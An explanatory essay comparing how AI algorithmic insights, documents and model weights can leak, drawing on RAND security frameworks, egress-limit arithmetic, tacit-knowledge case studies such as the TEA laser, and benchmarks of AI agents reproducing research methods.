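# Why algorithmic insights leak differently from model weights and documents

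## Weights, documents and ideas as three kinds of secret

Companies that build advanced AI systems keep three kinds of secret. The first is a trained model's weights, a very large file of numbers that anyone who copies it can use to run the model. The second is written material, such as code, design documents and messages between staff. The third is the ideas that made the model good, some of which a researcher could explain in a short conversation. Ideas can leak without anyone copying a file, because people talk about their work and take what they know to new jobs. This matters to competitors, governments and anyone who wants outsiders to check how developers build AI.

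One discovery can take all of these forms. Suppose a developer finds that a language model learns more from the same text if the training program keeps returning to passages the model once predicted well but now predicts less well. The idea fits in that one sentence. The developer's researchers then write a twelve-page design document that covers how often to check for forgetting, how to tell forgetting from noise, how much of each batch of text to give to old passages, and which variants failed. Engineers turn the document into several thousand lines of code. The developer then runs the code for some months on thousands of chips to produce a trained model.

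At the end of the run, the developer has a set of model weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The weights of frontier models, the most capable of their day, already filled terabytes when RAND (2024), a US research organisation, studied how to protect them in *Securing AI Model Weights*. The design document and the code are far smaller, but all three are artifacts, things that somebody must copy, photograph or carry off in order to leak. The replay technique is an algorithmic insight, meaning a technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. People usually write insights down, but an insight can also leave in someone's memory. An insight is normally one ingredient of a training recipe, the full combination of techniques, settings and data choices behind a model.

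### What counts as an algorithmic insight

In July 2026 six RAND researchers extended the earlier work from weights to ideas. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic insights as "novel techniques, methods, or design know-how" that materially improve an AI system by making it more efficient, more capable or easier to deploy. The definition excludes weights, raw datasets and computing power. It also excludes machine-learning knowledge that is already public, unless a developer has packaged it into a proprietary implementation.

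Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include practical implementations in their definition of an insight, so the replay code is both an artifact and an insight. The three kinds of secret therefore overlap. A recipe can be in code, in documents and in its developers' memories all at once, which exposes it to hacking, document theft and leading questions in conversation. For this reason, they decline to match particular security measures to particular types of insight.

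They sort insights by the stage of a model's life. Training-time insights change how developers design and train the base model. The replay trick would belong here, as does the discovery that developers with a fixed computing budget had often trained models that were too big on too little text. Post-training insights improve a base model afterwards, usually at low cost. The best-known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which steers a model towards answers people prefer. Inference insights make a finished model faster, cheaper or better in use. In speculative decoding, for instance, a small model drafts text and a large one checks it.

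The sorting is loose, since distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's output, is listed as both a training method and an inference method. We can't infer much about how an insight might leak from whether it applies to training or inference, though that does affect who could use it.

Six properties are more helpful for understanding leaks. Size is how much information the insight contains. The replay idea fits in a sentence, while a complete custom training pipeline can take tens of thousands of lines of code. Access is how many people need the insight to do their jobs, which can differ between an idea and its details. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, guessed in the 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that probably only dozens of people at a given laboratory need the key implementation details of a breakthrough, even if more need the basic idea. Medium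 is where the insight is held, which might be a document, a codebase, a slide deck, the weights or somebody's head. Observability is whether outsiders can work the insight out from the product. Someone chatting with the finished model could not tell that its training had revisited old passages. By contrast, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer the concept of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

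The other two properties affect how much a thief would want the insight. Transferability is how well it carries over to other models, hardware or tasks. Replay, for example, might help any model that learns from text, or only models built the way this developer builds them. Shelf life is how long the insight gives its holder an advantage before something better replaces it or somebody else finds it. This could be weeks or years.

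Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Bulk makes a secret harder to leak, but a valuable insight can be small. Their main example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, which is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Their view is a judgement based on consulting 20 experts and scanning the literature, not on measuring a sample of insights. Selection effects are also a concern, because the insights everyone can name are the ones that spread, and know-how that is hard to explain is less likely to become famous.

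### What a thief gets

Someone who steals weights can use them immediately. RAND listed only two other requirements, the computing power to run the model and its architecture, meaning its structure before training. Running the model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (word fragments) at the time. Training reportedly cost far more, at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The weights are the product of that spending and of the data and research behind it.

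Someone who steals a model's weights gets only that model, which becomes outdated. Aschenbrenner argued in Situational Awareness that stealing GPT-4 without the underlying recipe would not help the Chinese state much. An algorithmic insight instead helps whoever learns it build later models, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call a generative advantage. An adversary who had learned the core of RLHF before researchers published it would have had no model to run, but could have made every language model it trained afterwards more useful.

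A stolen recipe is of little use to someone without the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out, and experiments suggest that computing power matters even more than one might expect. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared how much computation small transformers and LSTMs, an older design that takes in text strictly in sequence, needed to reach the same accuracy. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at an easy target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one, which takes more computation to reach. Most of the later refinements tested gave less than a twofold gain each, and as a group they helped about equally at every size tried. If the pattern holds for much larger models, which the experiments reach only by extrapolation, then some of the biggest ideas are most useful to whoever already has the most chips, and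 a small group that stole the transformer would have got only a fraction of its value.

This is less true of post-training and inference insights. Many of them take few resources to apply, so a small team could use one to strengthen a model whose weights are already public. A thief who cannot use an insight can still sell it.

The contrast between immediate and generative value also weakens as AI systems do more research, because a stolen model that can do AI research is a source of new ideas as well as a product. Aschenbrenner worried most about the theft of an automated researcher's weights, because the thief could use the model to find new insights straight away.

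### Data hazards and idea hazards

Long before the current worry about AI secrets, Bostrom (2011) drew a related distinction in *Information Hazards*, a philosopher's catalogue of the ways true information can do harm. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without a detailed specification. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a "suitably prepared developer" needs, since "the details can be figured out".

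Weights are a nearly pure data hazard. They are arguably a purer case than a weapon blueprint, because using them mostly just requires computers, while a weapon still has to be built from its blueprint.

Algorithmic insights fit Bostrom's distinction less well. The one-sentence version of replay is an idea hazard, and Bostrom's reference to a "suitably prepared developer" fits the point about chips and engineers. The design document, with its settings and its list of failures, is closer to a blueprint. Algorithmic insights can therefore fall on either side of his line, depending on how much work remains after someone hears the idea. Guarding the code achieves very little if the replay sentence is circulating and a competent rival could turn it into working code in a week, but the sentence gives away much less if that would take a year of failed experiments.

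Bostrom also observes that demonstrating that something is possible can prompt others to replicate it. A developer who releases a surprisingly good model therefore shows rivals that such performance is possible, even if the method stays secret. He adds that some information is implicit, such as a firm's processes and organisational structure, which a competitor might imitate. Much laboratory skill seems to be of this kind, or to be tacit knowledge, which its holder cannot fully put into words, and neither "data" nor "idea" describes it well.

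### Where the boundaries blur

Someone who steals weights also gets some insights. A weight file consists of tables of numbers. How many tables there are and their dimensions depend on the model's layers, so an engineer with the file can often work out much of the architecture. RAND noted this possibility in 2024. The 2026 framework accordingly treats protection for insights as an addition to protection for weights.

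The weights also contain traces of the training data. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) describes a way to search a large body of text for a substitute for the unknown data a developer used in fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model). In some cases, models trained on the substitute performed nearly as well as the original model, so a thief may not need the actual data.

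*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating one part of the training recipe, the proportions in which a developer mixed different kinds of text. The method blends the weights from before and after fine-tuning to make a series of intermediate models. For each one, it measures how strongly each kind of text would have moved the model in the direction it actually went. Text that would have moved it strongly in that direction probably made up a large share of the mix. On BERT, a small language model from 2018, the best version of the method missed the true shares by under 5 percentage points on average, compared with about 15 for a guess of equal shares. On GPT-2 the error was about 10 points.

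Both models are tiny by current standards, and each fine-tuning set held only 5,000 examples. The method also needs the original base model and samples from the same source as the training data. A thief with one frontier weight file might have neither, so the result does not automatically carry over to that case. A mixture of ingredients is also easier to recover than a procedure like replay, which may leave no recognisable mark in the final weights. Still, weights do leak some insights. The reverse is not true, since someone who hears the replay sentence gets no weights and still has to pay for a training run.

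Some insights pose the opposite problem because they are too long to explain aloud. In March 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, accidentally published the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. Nolan (2026), reporting for *Fortune*, put the leak at around 500,000 lines across roughly 1,900 files. According to TechSpot, much of it ran the tool's orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the model's work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count this kind of scaffolding among inference insights. Yet the code leaked as an artifact, a 59.8-megabyte debugging file in a public release from which anyone could reconstruct the source. Copies were on the code-sharing site GitHub within hours.

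An engineer could have left with the few most important design choices in memory, but not with half a million lines of code. Developers who analyzed the copies could then pass those choices on in conversation. It therefore makes more sense to ask how each form of a technique could leak than to classify the whole technique as one kind of secret.

### Why outsiders come into it

Overseers are people outside a developer's management, such as regulators or independent evaluators, who check whether its AI development is safe, and much of their work is testing models. At a March 2025 Council on Foreign Relations event, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive said that government AI institutes test the company's models, and conceded that no amount of testing beforehand can establish for certain what a model can do. Knowing how the developer trained the model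 can reduce that uncertainty. An overseer who had heard about the replay technique would think to check whether the model recites private text, since models tend to memorise passages they see repeatedly. A developer might therefore explain its methods to get better tests, or because a law or an agreement requires it. Either way, someone who works elsewhere then knows the idea, and the developer cannot delete it from that person's memory.

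## How much information has to get out

Ideas leak differently from weights partly because they are much smaller. The weights of a frontier model are enormous, and a developer can keep every copy on a small number of servers. It can then limit how much data leaves those servers and look for anyone sending out more than usual. An idea that takes a few minutes to explain is too small for such limits to stop, and a person can pass it on without using the network.

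This argument works well for a complete model and for a short explanation, but less well for cases in between, such as a compressed copy of a model or a long piece of code.

### The sizes compared

One trillion 16-bit model weights take up 1.6 × 10^13 bits, or 2 terabytes. Copying them takes about 44 hours over a connection that carries 100 megabits a second, and about 185 days if the developer limits outgoing data to 1 megabit a second. Reading them aloud at one number a second, without stopping, would take about 32,000 years.

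A 3,000-character description of a training technique, about 500 words, has room for the replay idea, the reason it works and the most important settings. It takes three or four minutes to say aloud. As plain text it is 24,000 bits, so the weights are more than 600 million times as large.

The table adds intermediate cases. Its last column uses RAND's 2024 estimate that a researcher can read no more than about 100 bits a second. The code is 50,000 lines of 40 characters each.

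| What gets out | Size | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second | At 100 bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights, 16 bits each | 2 terabytes | 44 hours | 185 days | 5,000 years |
| All the weights, cut to 4 bits each | 500 gigabytes | 11 hours | 46 days | 1,300 years |
| A quarter of the 4-bit weights | 125 gigabytes | 3 hours | 12 days | 320 years |
| Code for a training pipeline | 2 megabytes | 0.2 seconds | 16 seconds | 44 hours |
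| A 3,000-character description | 3 kilobytes | under a millisecond | 0.02 seconds | 4 minutes |

The table includes the second and third rows because a thief may not need all 2 terabytes. Models still perform decently when engineers round each weight to 4 bits. Many frontier models are also mixtures of experts, which send each piece of text through only part of the network, so a fraction of the weights might be useful without the rest. For these reasons, RAND advised developers to assume the effective size of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the file, and preferably even smaller.

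That correction leaves defenders much less time. At 1 megabit a second, a theft that would have taken half a year takes less than two weeks. The reduced copy is still about 40 million times the size of the description. That gap would close only if much smaller models became dangerous, and RAND noted that limits on outgoing data might then become unworkable.

### Using the weights without reading them

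Two terabytes fits on a pocket-sized drive, so the size of the weights protects them only if the developer controls every way data can leave the machines that hold them. RAND's 2024 framework relies on this kind of control. It describes five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker, from amateurs at level 1 to the top operations of the most capable states at level 5. From level 2, the developer keeps weights only on servers. From level 3, it also restricts them to a few centrally managed locations, and employees work with them through software that makes copying difficult.

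Researchers sometimes need more freedom than that software allows. RAND's suggestions include letting them run any code they like on the server while limiting how much output comes back, and letting them work without output limits on an isolated computer, in a room that no electronic device may enter or leave. RAND acknowledged that the isolated room relies on the assumption that people's memories and sheets of paper can't carry much. That assumption is safe for weights, since nobody will memorise a useful share of a trillion numbers, but an engineer could leave the room knowing exactly how the replay technique works.

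These arrangements are tolerable because hardly anyone needs to read the weights themselves. Researchers mostly want the model's answers or statistics about the weights, and both can be small. Sella Nevo, whose team wrote the framework, used charts as an example in an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). A chart sent as a picture uses a lot of data, but the server can send only the numbers behind it, and the researcher's computer can draw the chart. The developer can then limit the output to roughly what a person can take in.

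Nevo also gave a reason for restricting who can read the weights. If 50 employees have full access, and the chief executive is 98% sure that each would never steal the file, the chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98^50, or about 36%. The chance of a leak is therefore about 64%. According to Nevo, even the companies that took security most seriously in 2024 gave hundreds of people access.

The two-thirds figure depends heavily on the 98%, which is illustrative. With 99.9% confidence in each person, the chance of a leak falls to about 5%. The calculation also treats each employee's decision as independent of the others. Still, it shows one reason ideas are harder to protect than weights, and that reason has little to do with size. A developer can let 50 people use a model without letting any of them read the file, but it has to tell 50 engineers what the replay technique is before they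 can implement it. If dozens of people need the details of a breakthrough, as Aschenbrenner guessed, the developer has to trust all of them.

### How low the limits can go

RAND gave example figures for limits on outgoing data. At level 3, the server that runs researchers' own code might be limited to returning less than 1% of the weights' size in a year. At level 4, the limit covers every connection out of the protected site, and the hardware enforces it, for example through cables that can't carry much data. RAND suggested a total limit of 5% of the weights' size a year, but said the right threshold needed more research.

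For the trillion-weight model, a limit of 5% a year is 100 gigabytes, or about 25,000 bits a second. A thief who used all of it would need 20 years to take the full weights and five years to take the 4-bit version. The 3,000-character description would take about one second. Lowering the limit to 1% a year would raise that to five seconds, and a limit low enough to stop the description would also stop researchers from getting any results.

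At level 5, the example limit is looser. Up to 50 gigabytes a month may leave the isolated network, which is enough for the 4-bit weights in ten months. But transfers should be rare, and several people have to review and approve each one, so much of the protection comes from the reviewers. In principle, they could also catch a written description of a secret technique if they knew enough to recognise it, but they can't review what a researcher remembers.

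The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to that work.

A popular product creates a further problem because it has to send out data. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo estimated that ChatGPT was already producing at least 100 billion bits of answers a day in 2024. A single site serving that traffic for the trillion-weight model would use up the 5% yearly allowance in eight days. Although the traffic contains answers rather than weights, each answer reveals a little about the weights that produced it. Experts' assessments of reconstructing a whole model this way ranged from trivial to mathematically impossible. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that researchers have recovered one component of some OpenAI models through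 ordinary customer access. A developer with many customers therefore has to restrict both the kind and amount of output they can get.

Anthropic is one developer that says it limits outgoing data. When it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in May 2025, it described more than 100 security controls. It presented many of them as ordinary good practice, such as requiring two people to authorise access to the weights, but singled out "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" as more specific to protecting a model. These restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold the weights, and security systems can block unusual volumes of traffic that may indicate a theft.

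Anthropic did not give a rate. It said it expected the limits to eventually become low enough that even an attacker deep inside its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed, which implies that the limits were not yet that low. The company also said that introducing the limits had forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect attacks.

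Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* promises protections at least as rigorous as those in place in February 2026. It also records that in May 2026 the company doubted that going further, with isolated networks, was feasible within one to two years. By October the company had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had put less effort into the accompanying physical security.

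The public version of the roadmap leaves out some passages, partly to protect intellectual property and partly to avoid helping attackers. Every full-time employee receives the complete version. Limits on outgoing data might make it very hard for an employee to take a model, but they wouldn't stop that employee from discussing the missing passages over dinner.

### The routes that insights take

RAND made this point about size in 2024. It started with weights partly because a model's architecture is much smaller and could leave over a network or in an engineer's memory. More people also need to know the architecture. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied insights, they reused the 2024 list of ways to steal weights and asked what they needed to add.

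The researchers held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty experts took part, ten in person and ten by submitting their views separately. The researchers also interviewed eight experts individually. The experts judged whether attackers of different strengths could use each route, and the researchers combined these judgements into scores. They also searched the literature for supporting evidence and real cases.

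The resulting list has 44 routes. The researchers carried 38 of them over from the work on weights, including hacking, bribery, theft of devices and attacks through suppliers. Six are new:

- former employees who pass on what they know
- elicitation, in which someone draws secrets out of an employee through apparently innocent conversation
- watching or listening from outside a building
- recording devices inside a building
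- looking over someone's shoulder at a screen
- tampering with training data so that a model later leaks secrets

All but the last of these routes work because people can see, hear, remember and repeat an insight. Some of the old routes also become more serious, so counting only the new ones understates the change. A spy who listens in on an office might pick up something that helps with one step of a plan to steal weights, but overhearing a discussion of the replay technique may be enough to steal the technique itself.

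The experts rated several routes as feasible even for the weakest class of attacker, roughly one person with limited security skills, a few days and up to $1,000. These routes included former employees, exposed passwords, badly configured systems, tricking staff and compromised software from suppliers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that they depend mainly on human and organisational failures by the defender, so the attacker needs little technical skill.

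That explanation fits an exposed password better than a former employee. A developer can fix a badly configured system but can't take back what an employee learned by doing the job properly. The employee may not realise that the knowledge is proprietary.

A high feasibility rating means that a weak attacker could use a route, but it doesn't measure how common such leaks are. The evidence for leaks from memory is also thinner than the rating might suggest. The study's only example of the former-employee route involves copied files. It is a 2025 US indictment that accused a technology worker of uploading proprietary information before leaving to start a company.

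Most of the experts worked in security, including three who specialised in attacks that exploit people, and only one had expertise in AI research. They were therefore better placed to judge whether somebody could get an engineer to talk about a technique than whether a rival could rebuild it from what the engineer said. A short description may not be enough to rebuild it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend protecting insights through compartmentalization, which means dividing secrets so that each person knows only the part their work requires. This reduces the number of people who could give away a complete training recipe by any route. At lower levels, it can be as simple as sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. At the highest level, their measures include a ban on remote work on insights, travel restrictions and on-site living quarters.

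Those measures restrict people instead of data, and they would do far more damage to ordinary research than a limit on traffic from a few servers. But an idea is so small that a traffic limit wouldn't stop it from leaking. The experts mostly agreed that the threat was real and that strong security was expensive, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth the disruption.

### Insights too long to explain

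An insight is somewhat harder to leak if it is too long to explain aloud. Just reading the 50,000-line pipeline in the table, without trying to memorise it, would take more than a working week at 100 bits a second.

This protection disappears once somebody can copy the file. The pipeline is a million times smaller than the weights, so under the limit of 5% of the weights' size a year, it would get out in about ten minutes. The leaked Claude Code file, about 30 times as big as the pipeline, would have needed only eight minutes at 1 megabit a second. That file leaked through a public release, so limits on the servers that held Anthropic's weights would have made no difference. Long insights are therefore too big to carry in memory but small enough to get past limits designed around weights.

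A developer could set much tighter limits for code, but engineers have to read, change and test code all day, so a large flow of it to an engineer's computer is often routine. A large flow of weights is suspicious because almost nobody needs one. Code also tends to spread to laptops, shared documents and chat messages. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise developers to centralise insights as much as they can, but think complete isolation would be extremely difficult and perhaps infeasible.

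The RAND researchers saw no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Their summary makes the slightly stronger claim that some of the properties that make insights valuable, such as being compact and easy to transfer, also make them hard to secure. Even if only the first judgement is right, a developer can't protect a few large assets, such as its code, and assume that the rest is unimportant.

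A long pipeline can also seem safer than it is when it depends on a few good decisions. An engineer could tell a competitor in minutes what those decisions were and which promising alternatives failed. The competitor would still have to write the missing code, which would be harder if much of the engineer's skill went into parts that nobody thought to mention.

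## What people can carry in memory and what gets lost

A person can remember a short description of a method and take it from one developer to a rival, but it only helps if the rival can rebuild the method from it. People forget numbers, and they often can't explain how they do what they're good at. How easily an idea leaks through memory therefore depends on which parts of the method people remember and how easily a rival can work out the rest.

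### Four things a person may remember

Suppose an engineer who worked on the replay technique talks to a rival. The engineer might know four things:

- that the method works, meaning that returning to old text improved a large model
- the principle, which is to choose passages that the model has begun to forget
- the exact settings, such as how often to check for forgetting
- the skill of making it work, such as noticing early in a training run that the program is mistaking noise for forgetting

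A handful of settings is easy to remember, but a full training recipe can have far more than anyone would memorise. The skill involved is even harder to pass on because much of it is tacit knowledge. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who introduced this idea, summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". For example, someone who can ride a bicycle usually can't explain how they keep their balance.

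Some know-how is unspoken only because nobody has asked about it. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, allow for this by defining tacit knowledge as knowledge that people have not put into explicit form, and perhaps cannot. An engineer who never wrote down why one version of replay failed might explain it clearly in conversation, so a rival who asks good questions can learn more than the documents contain.

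Engineers who join a rival also take their tacit knowledge with them and can use it there without having to explain it. Being hard to explain therefore protects this knowledge less against job changes than against leaks in conversation, though studies of hiring are needed to show how much firms gain from such moves.

### The TEA laser

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) follows a technique from the laboratory that invented it to those that tried to copy it. In the late 1960s, physicists wanted to make gas lasers more powerful by raising the gas pressure, but electricity tends to jump through high-pressure gas in an arc instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, solved the problem in 1968 by sending very short pulses of current across the laser. It kept the design secret for two years before announcing the "transversely excited atmospheric pressure"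 laser, or TEA laser, in early 1970.

In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories, two in government and five in universities, that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them, and later at five North American laboratories that had helped the technique reach Britain. The equipment was fairly cheap, at £500 to £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days.

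Although plenty of written information was available, nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, and several people had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had each learned from a laboratory that already had one, through visits, phone calls or staff exchanges. They often had to go back with more questions after a first attempt failed. Four of the 12 transfers Collins mapped involved somebody spending a long period at another laboratory.

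Collins heard of two attempts to learn to build the laser from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, and both failed. This suggests that a technique may not pass from person to person as easily as gossip. If replay were similar, a friend who heard about it from the engineer at dinner could repeat the explanation accurately and still not help a third person use it.

Personal contact supplied details that the experts had not thought to mention, or did not know were important. For instance, a scientist at Origin realised that another laboratory's laser worked because of an electrical property of its transformer, which people had thought insignificant. The scientist noticed this only because of previous experience with the lasers.

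The electrodes caused a more expensive problem. One laboratory received equations for their shape, got the impression that it had to follow them very precisely, and found the electrodes impossible to make. Another British laboratory had succeeded with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated that talking to these laboratories could have saved the first one perhaps six months and £2,000.

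But "a rough shape will do" is easy to say, and the laboratory only needed to hear it from the right person. This part of the story is therefore better evidence that a small omission can matter a lot than that skills can't be put into words. Some omissions were deliberate. A scientist at Origin said that a published article always contains enough to show that you have done something, but never enough for others to do it. Another admitted to telling visitors the truth, but not the whole truth. Collins thought that laboratories probably had an etiquette under which visitors could remember what they saw but not photograph it. The written instructions therefore failed because of secrecy as well as tacit knowledge, and Collins's interviews don't show precisely how much each contributed.

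Collins acknowledged that his case was probably unusually good for illustrating his argument. The field was new and experimental, so few scientists had picked up the necessary skills during their training. Tacit knowledge made copying the laser slower and less reliable, but the know-how still spread beyond Origin once people could visit and telephone each other.

### Designing nuclear weapons

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi drew on history and the recollections of weapons designers to argue that designing a bomb depends on judgement that people learn by working with experienced designers. If design work stopped and the last designers never trained successors, much of this judgement would disappear. Later builders would have the documents but would partly have to reinvent the weapon, and in that limited sense nuclear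 weapons could be "uninvented".

The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, but Soviet scientists did not test their own until 1949. The delay is some evidence that they lacked know-how, but it doesn't show this conclusively because many other things can delay a bomb. Dennis's partial list of what a country needs, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, includes enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, money and institutions that can manage a huge construction project.

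The main objection to MacKenzie and Spinardi comes from an experiment that removed those other obstacles by requiring only a design. In the 1960s, the Livermore laboratory in California recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about the inner workings of nuclear weapons. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the laboratory wanted to know whether a few capable physicists could produce a credible design from unclassified information alone. The three recruits did so within about three years, without an experienced designer to teach them.

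The experiment suggests that people with good general training can replace a lot of specialised judgement with public information and time. It doesn't show that the three could have turned their design into a reliable weapon, because nobody built the bomb. They also knew from the start that such a weapon was possible, which may have helped them search in the right places.

A training method is easier to test than a bomb. Once an engineer has written the code for replay, they can try it on a small model and see within an hour whether it helped. Such quick trial and error might let a rival rediscover settings and tricks that nobody explained.

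### Giving AI agents part of a method

Researchers can use AI agents, which are language models that can write and run code, to test how much description is needed to rebuild an algorithm. They can give one agent a single paragraph and another a detailed outline, then measure what each produces. This is difficult with people, because an engineer can't forget the first explanation before hearing the second.

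*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) is based on a public competition in which people try to train a small language model as fast as possible. Competitors start with shared code for GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, and try to reach a fixed level of accuracy on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between June 2024 and May 2025, they cut the time from 45 minutes to under three. They published the code for each record, so the researchers knew exactly what each improvement involved.

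The researchers turned 19 of these improvements into tasks. In each one, an agent received the code for the previous record and tried to match the next. Some agents had no hints. Others received pseudocode (an outline of the program's steps), a description in ordinary language, a short paper about the change, or a combination. The score was the fraction of the human speed-up that the agent recovered:

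(old record time − agent's time) ÷ (old record time − new record time)

If humans had cut the time from ten minutes to eight, for example, an agent that reached nine would score 50%.

The researchers tested four models with five methods of organising the agent's search. OpenAI's o3-mini performed best overall, and the ranges below cover its average scores across the five methods.

| What the agent received | Share of the speed-up recovered by o3-mini |
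|---|---|
| No hint | 20% at most |
| Description in ordinary language | 16–26% |
| Short paper | 12–25% |
| Pseudocode | 40–43% |
| All three | 24–46% |

Ordinary-language descriptions are the closest match to what an engineer might say in conversation, and they helped o3-mini only slightly. Pseudocode helped much more, presumably because it left fewer decisions to the agent, but the agent still recovered less than half of the gain. The agents also started with working code for everything except the latest improvement, which a rival with a different training program would not have.

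Errors also accumulated when Zhao and colleagues made o3-mini build on its own earlier attempts instead of the human code. Even with all three hints, it recovered about 60% of the first improvement, about 20% of the second and none of the third. A training recipe made of many connected insights may therefore be much harder to rebuild from descriptions than a single insight.

A full research paper contains more detail than these hints, but it also leaves things out. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could replicate 20 papers from a major 2024 machine-learning conference without seeing the original code. The papers' authors helped write marking schemes with 8,316 items and supplied clarifications that the agents could read. The best agent in the main test, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%.

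The papers were also difficult for the eight people the researchers recruited, who all had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning. On three of the papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, while an agent using OpenAI's o1 averaged 26.6%. The agent led at first because it wrote a lot of code quickly, but it made little progress after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day. In early 2025, neither a capable agent nor a trained person could reliably rebuild a method from a complete paper in a couple of days.

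### How much better agents had become by 2026

Agents have improved a great deal since then. On a version of PaperBench that grades code without running it, o1 scored 43.4% in 2025, and *ReproAgent* (2026) reports 73.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, also a 2025 model. But this version is a weak test, because code can look right and still give the wrong results. Starace and colleagues found only a modest correlation between o1's scores on it and on the full benchmark.

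In *What Papers Don't Tell You*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 to recreate methods from 40 recent papers on recommendation systems, time series and networks. When they ran the agent's code, its results differed from those of the official code by about 10% on average.

The researchers designed the agent around Collins's later work on tacit knowledge. It reads the code of related papers to find details that authors omit because specialists already know them, and it learns common tricks by reimplementing many similar papers. It also runs each attempt, compares the result with the published one and revises the code. Removing this last step hurt performance the most, increasing the average gap from about 10% to about 50% in the two fields where the researchers tested it. The agent could apparently recover much of what a paper's authors had learned through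 experience by revising its code until the results matched.

Li and colleagues define tacit knowledge as the decisions that an agent can't make from the paper alone but can make with related code and trial runs. This definition excludes anything the agent can't recover even with that help, so their work doesn't show that agents can recover all tacit knowledge. Their agent also knew what result to aim for, whereas someone who hears about a secret technique may not know how large the improvement should be, and may give up on a bad version too early.

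Hans and Bilionis reported even better results in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (July 2026). Coding agents worked on four papers three times each, without the original code, and matched all 158 results they set out to reproduce. When a paper omitted a setting, the agents tested possible values. But the agents chose which results to reproduce and what counted as a match. The papers were also several years old and well known, so the models may have learned about the methods, or even seen code for them, during training.

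Agents have made less progress in some other fields. In *PRBench* (2026), the best agent scored 34% on reproducing physics papers, and no agent reproduced a whole paper correctly, from reading it to producing the final numbers. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) found much higher success rates than PaperBench had, and attributes the difference partly to agents that can keep running and debugging code. However, those agents had the original studies' replication materials, including code, so they were working from artifacts instead of a description.

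AI agents have also started to improve the competition code that Zhao and colleagues used. In February 2026, *Aster* (2026) described the third AI system to contribute to the record. It cut the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds, mostly by making better use of the chips' memory. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) used the same competition in an experiment where one model proposed changes in general terms and a separate frontier model wrote the code. The researchers divided the work this way so that the first model could concentrate on ideas, which suggests that they thought the coding could be delegated.

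Together, these results make it likely that a capable agent can now turn a clear description of a small training method into working code, at least when testing the code takes little time and compute. A remembered principle is therefore more useful than it was in 2024, because the listener needs less help from someone skilled. The evidence is still indirect, because most of these agents had a complete paper, which contains far more than an engineer would say in conversation, and none of the 2026 studies varied the length of the description. Repeating the speedrunning experiment with the latest agents would be a better test.

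### Why frontier training is different

The main weakness in applying these experiments to frontier models is that the agents succeeded largely through repeated trials. The GPT-2 model in the speedrunning competition has 124 million weights and trains in minutes on one machine. A frontier run takes months on thousands of chips, so a developer can't restart it 20 times to find the right settings. Some faults also appear only at that scale, such as faulty data exchange between thousands of chips. An engineer who has seen such a fault may recognise it in an hour, but a coding agent that has practised on small models may not.

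Small experiments can produce ideas that work at scale. The speedrunning competition led to Muon, a new way of adjusting a model's weights during training, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI later used to train its large Kimi K2 model. The value of other methods changes with scale; for example, the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grew as the target became harder to reach. A rival who hears about replay therefore has to find out how well the method's small-scale results hold at larger scale.

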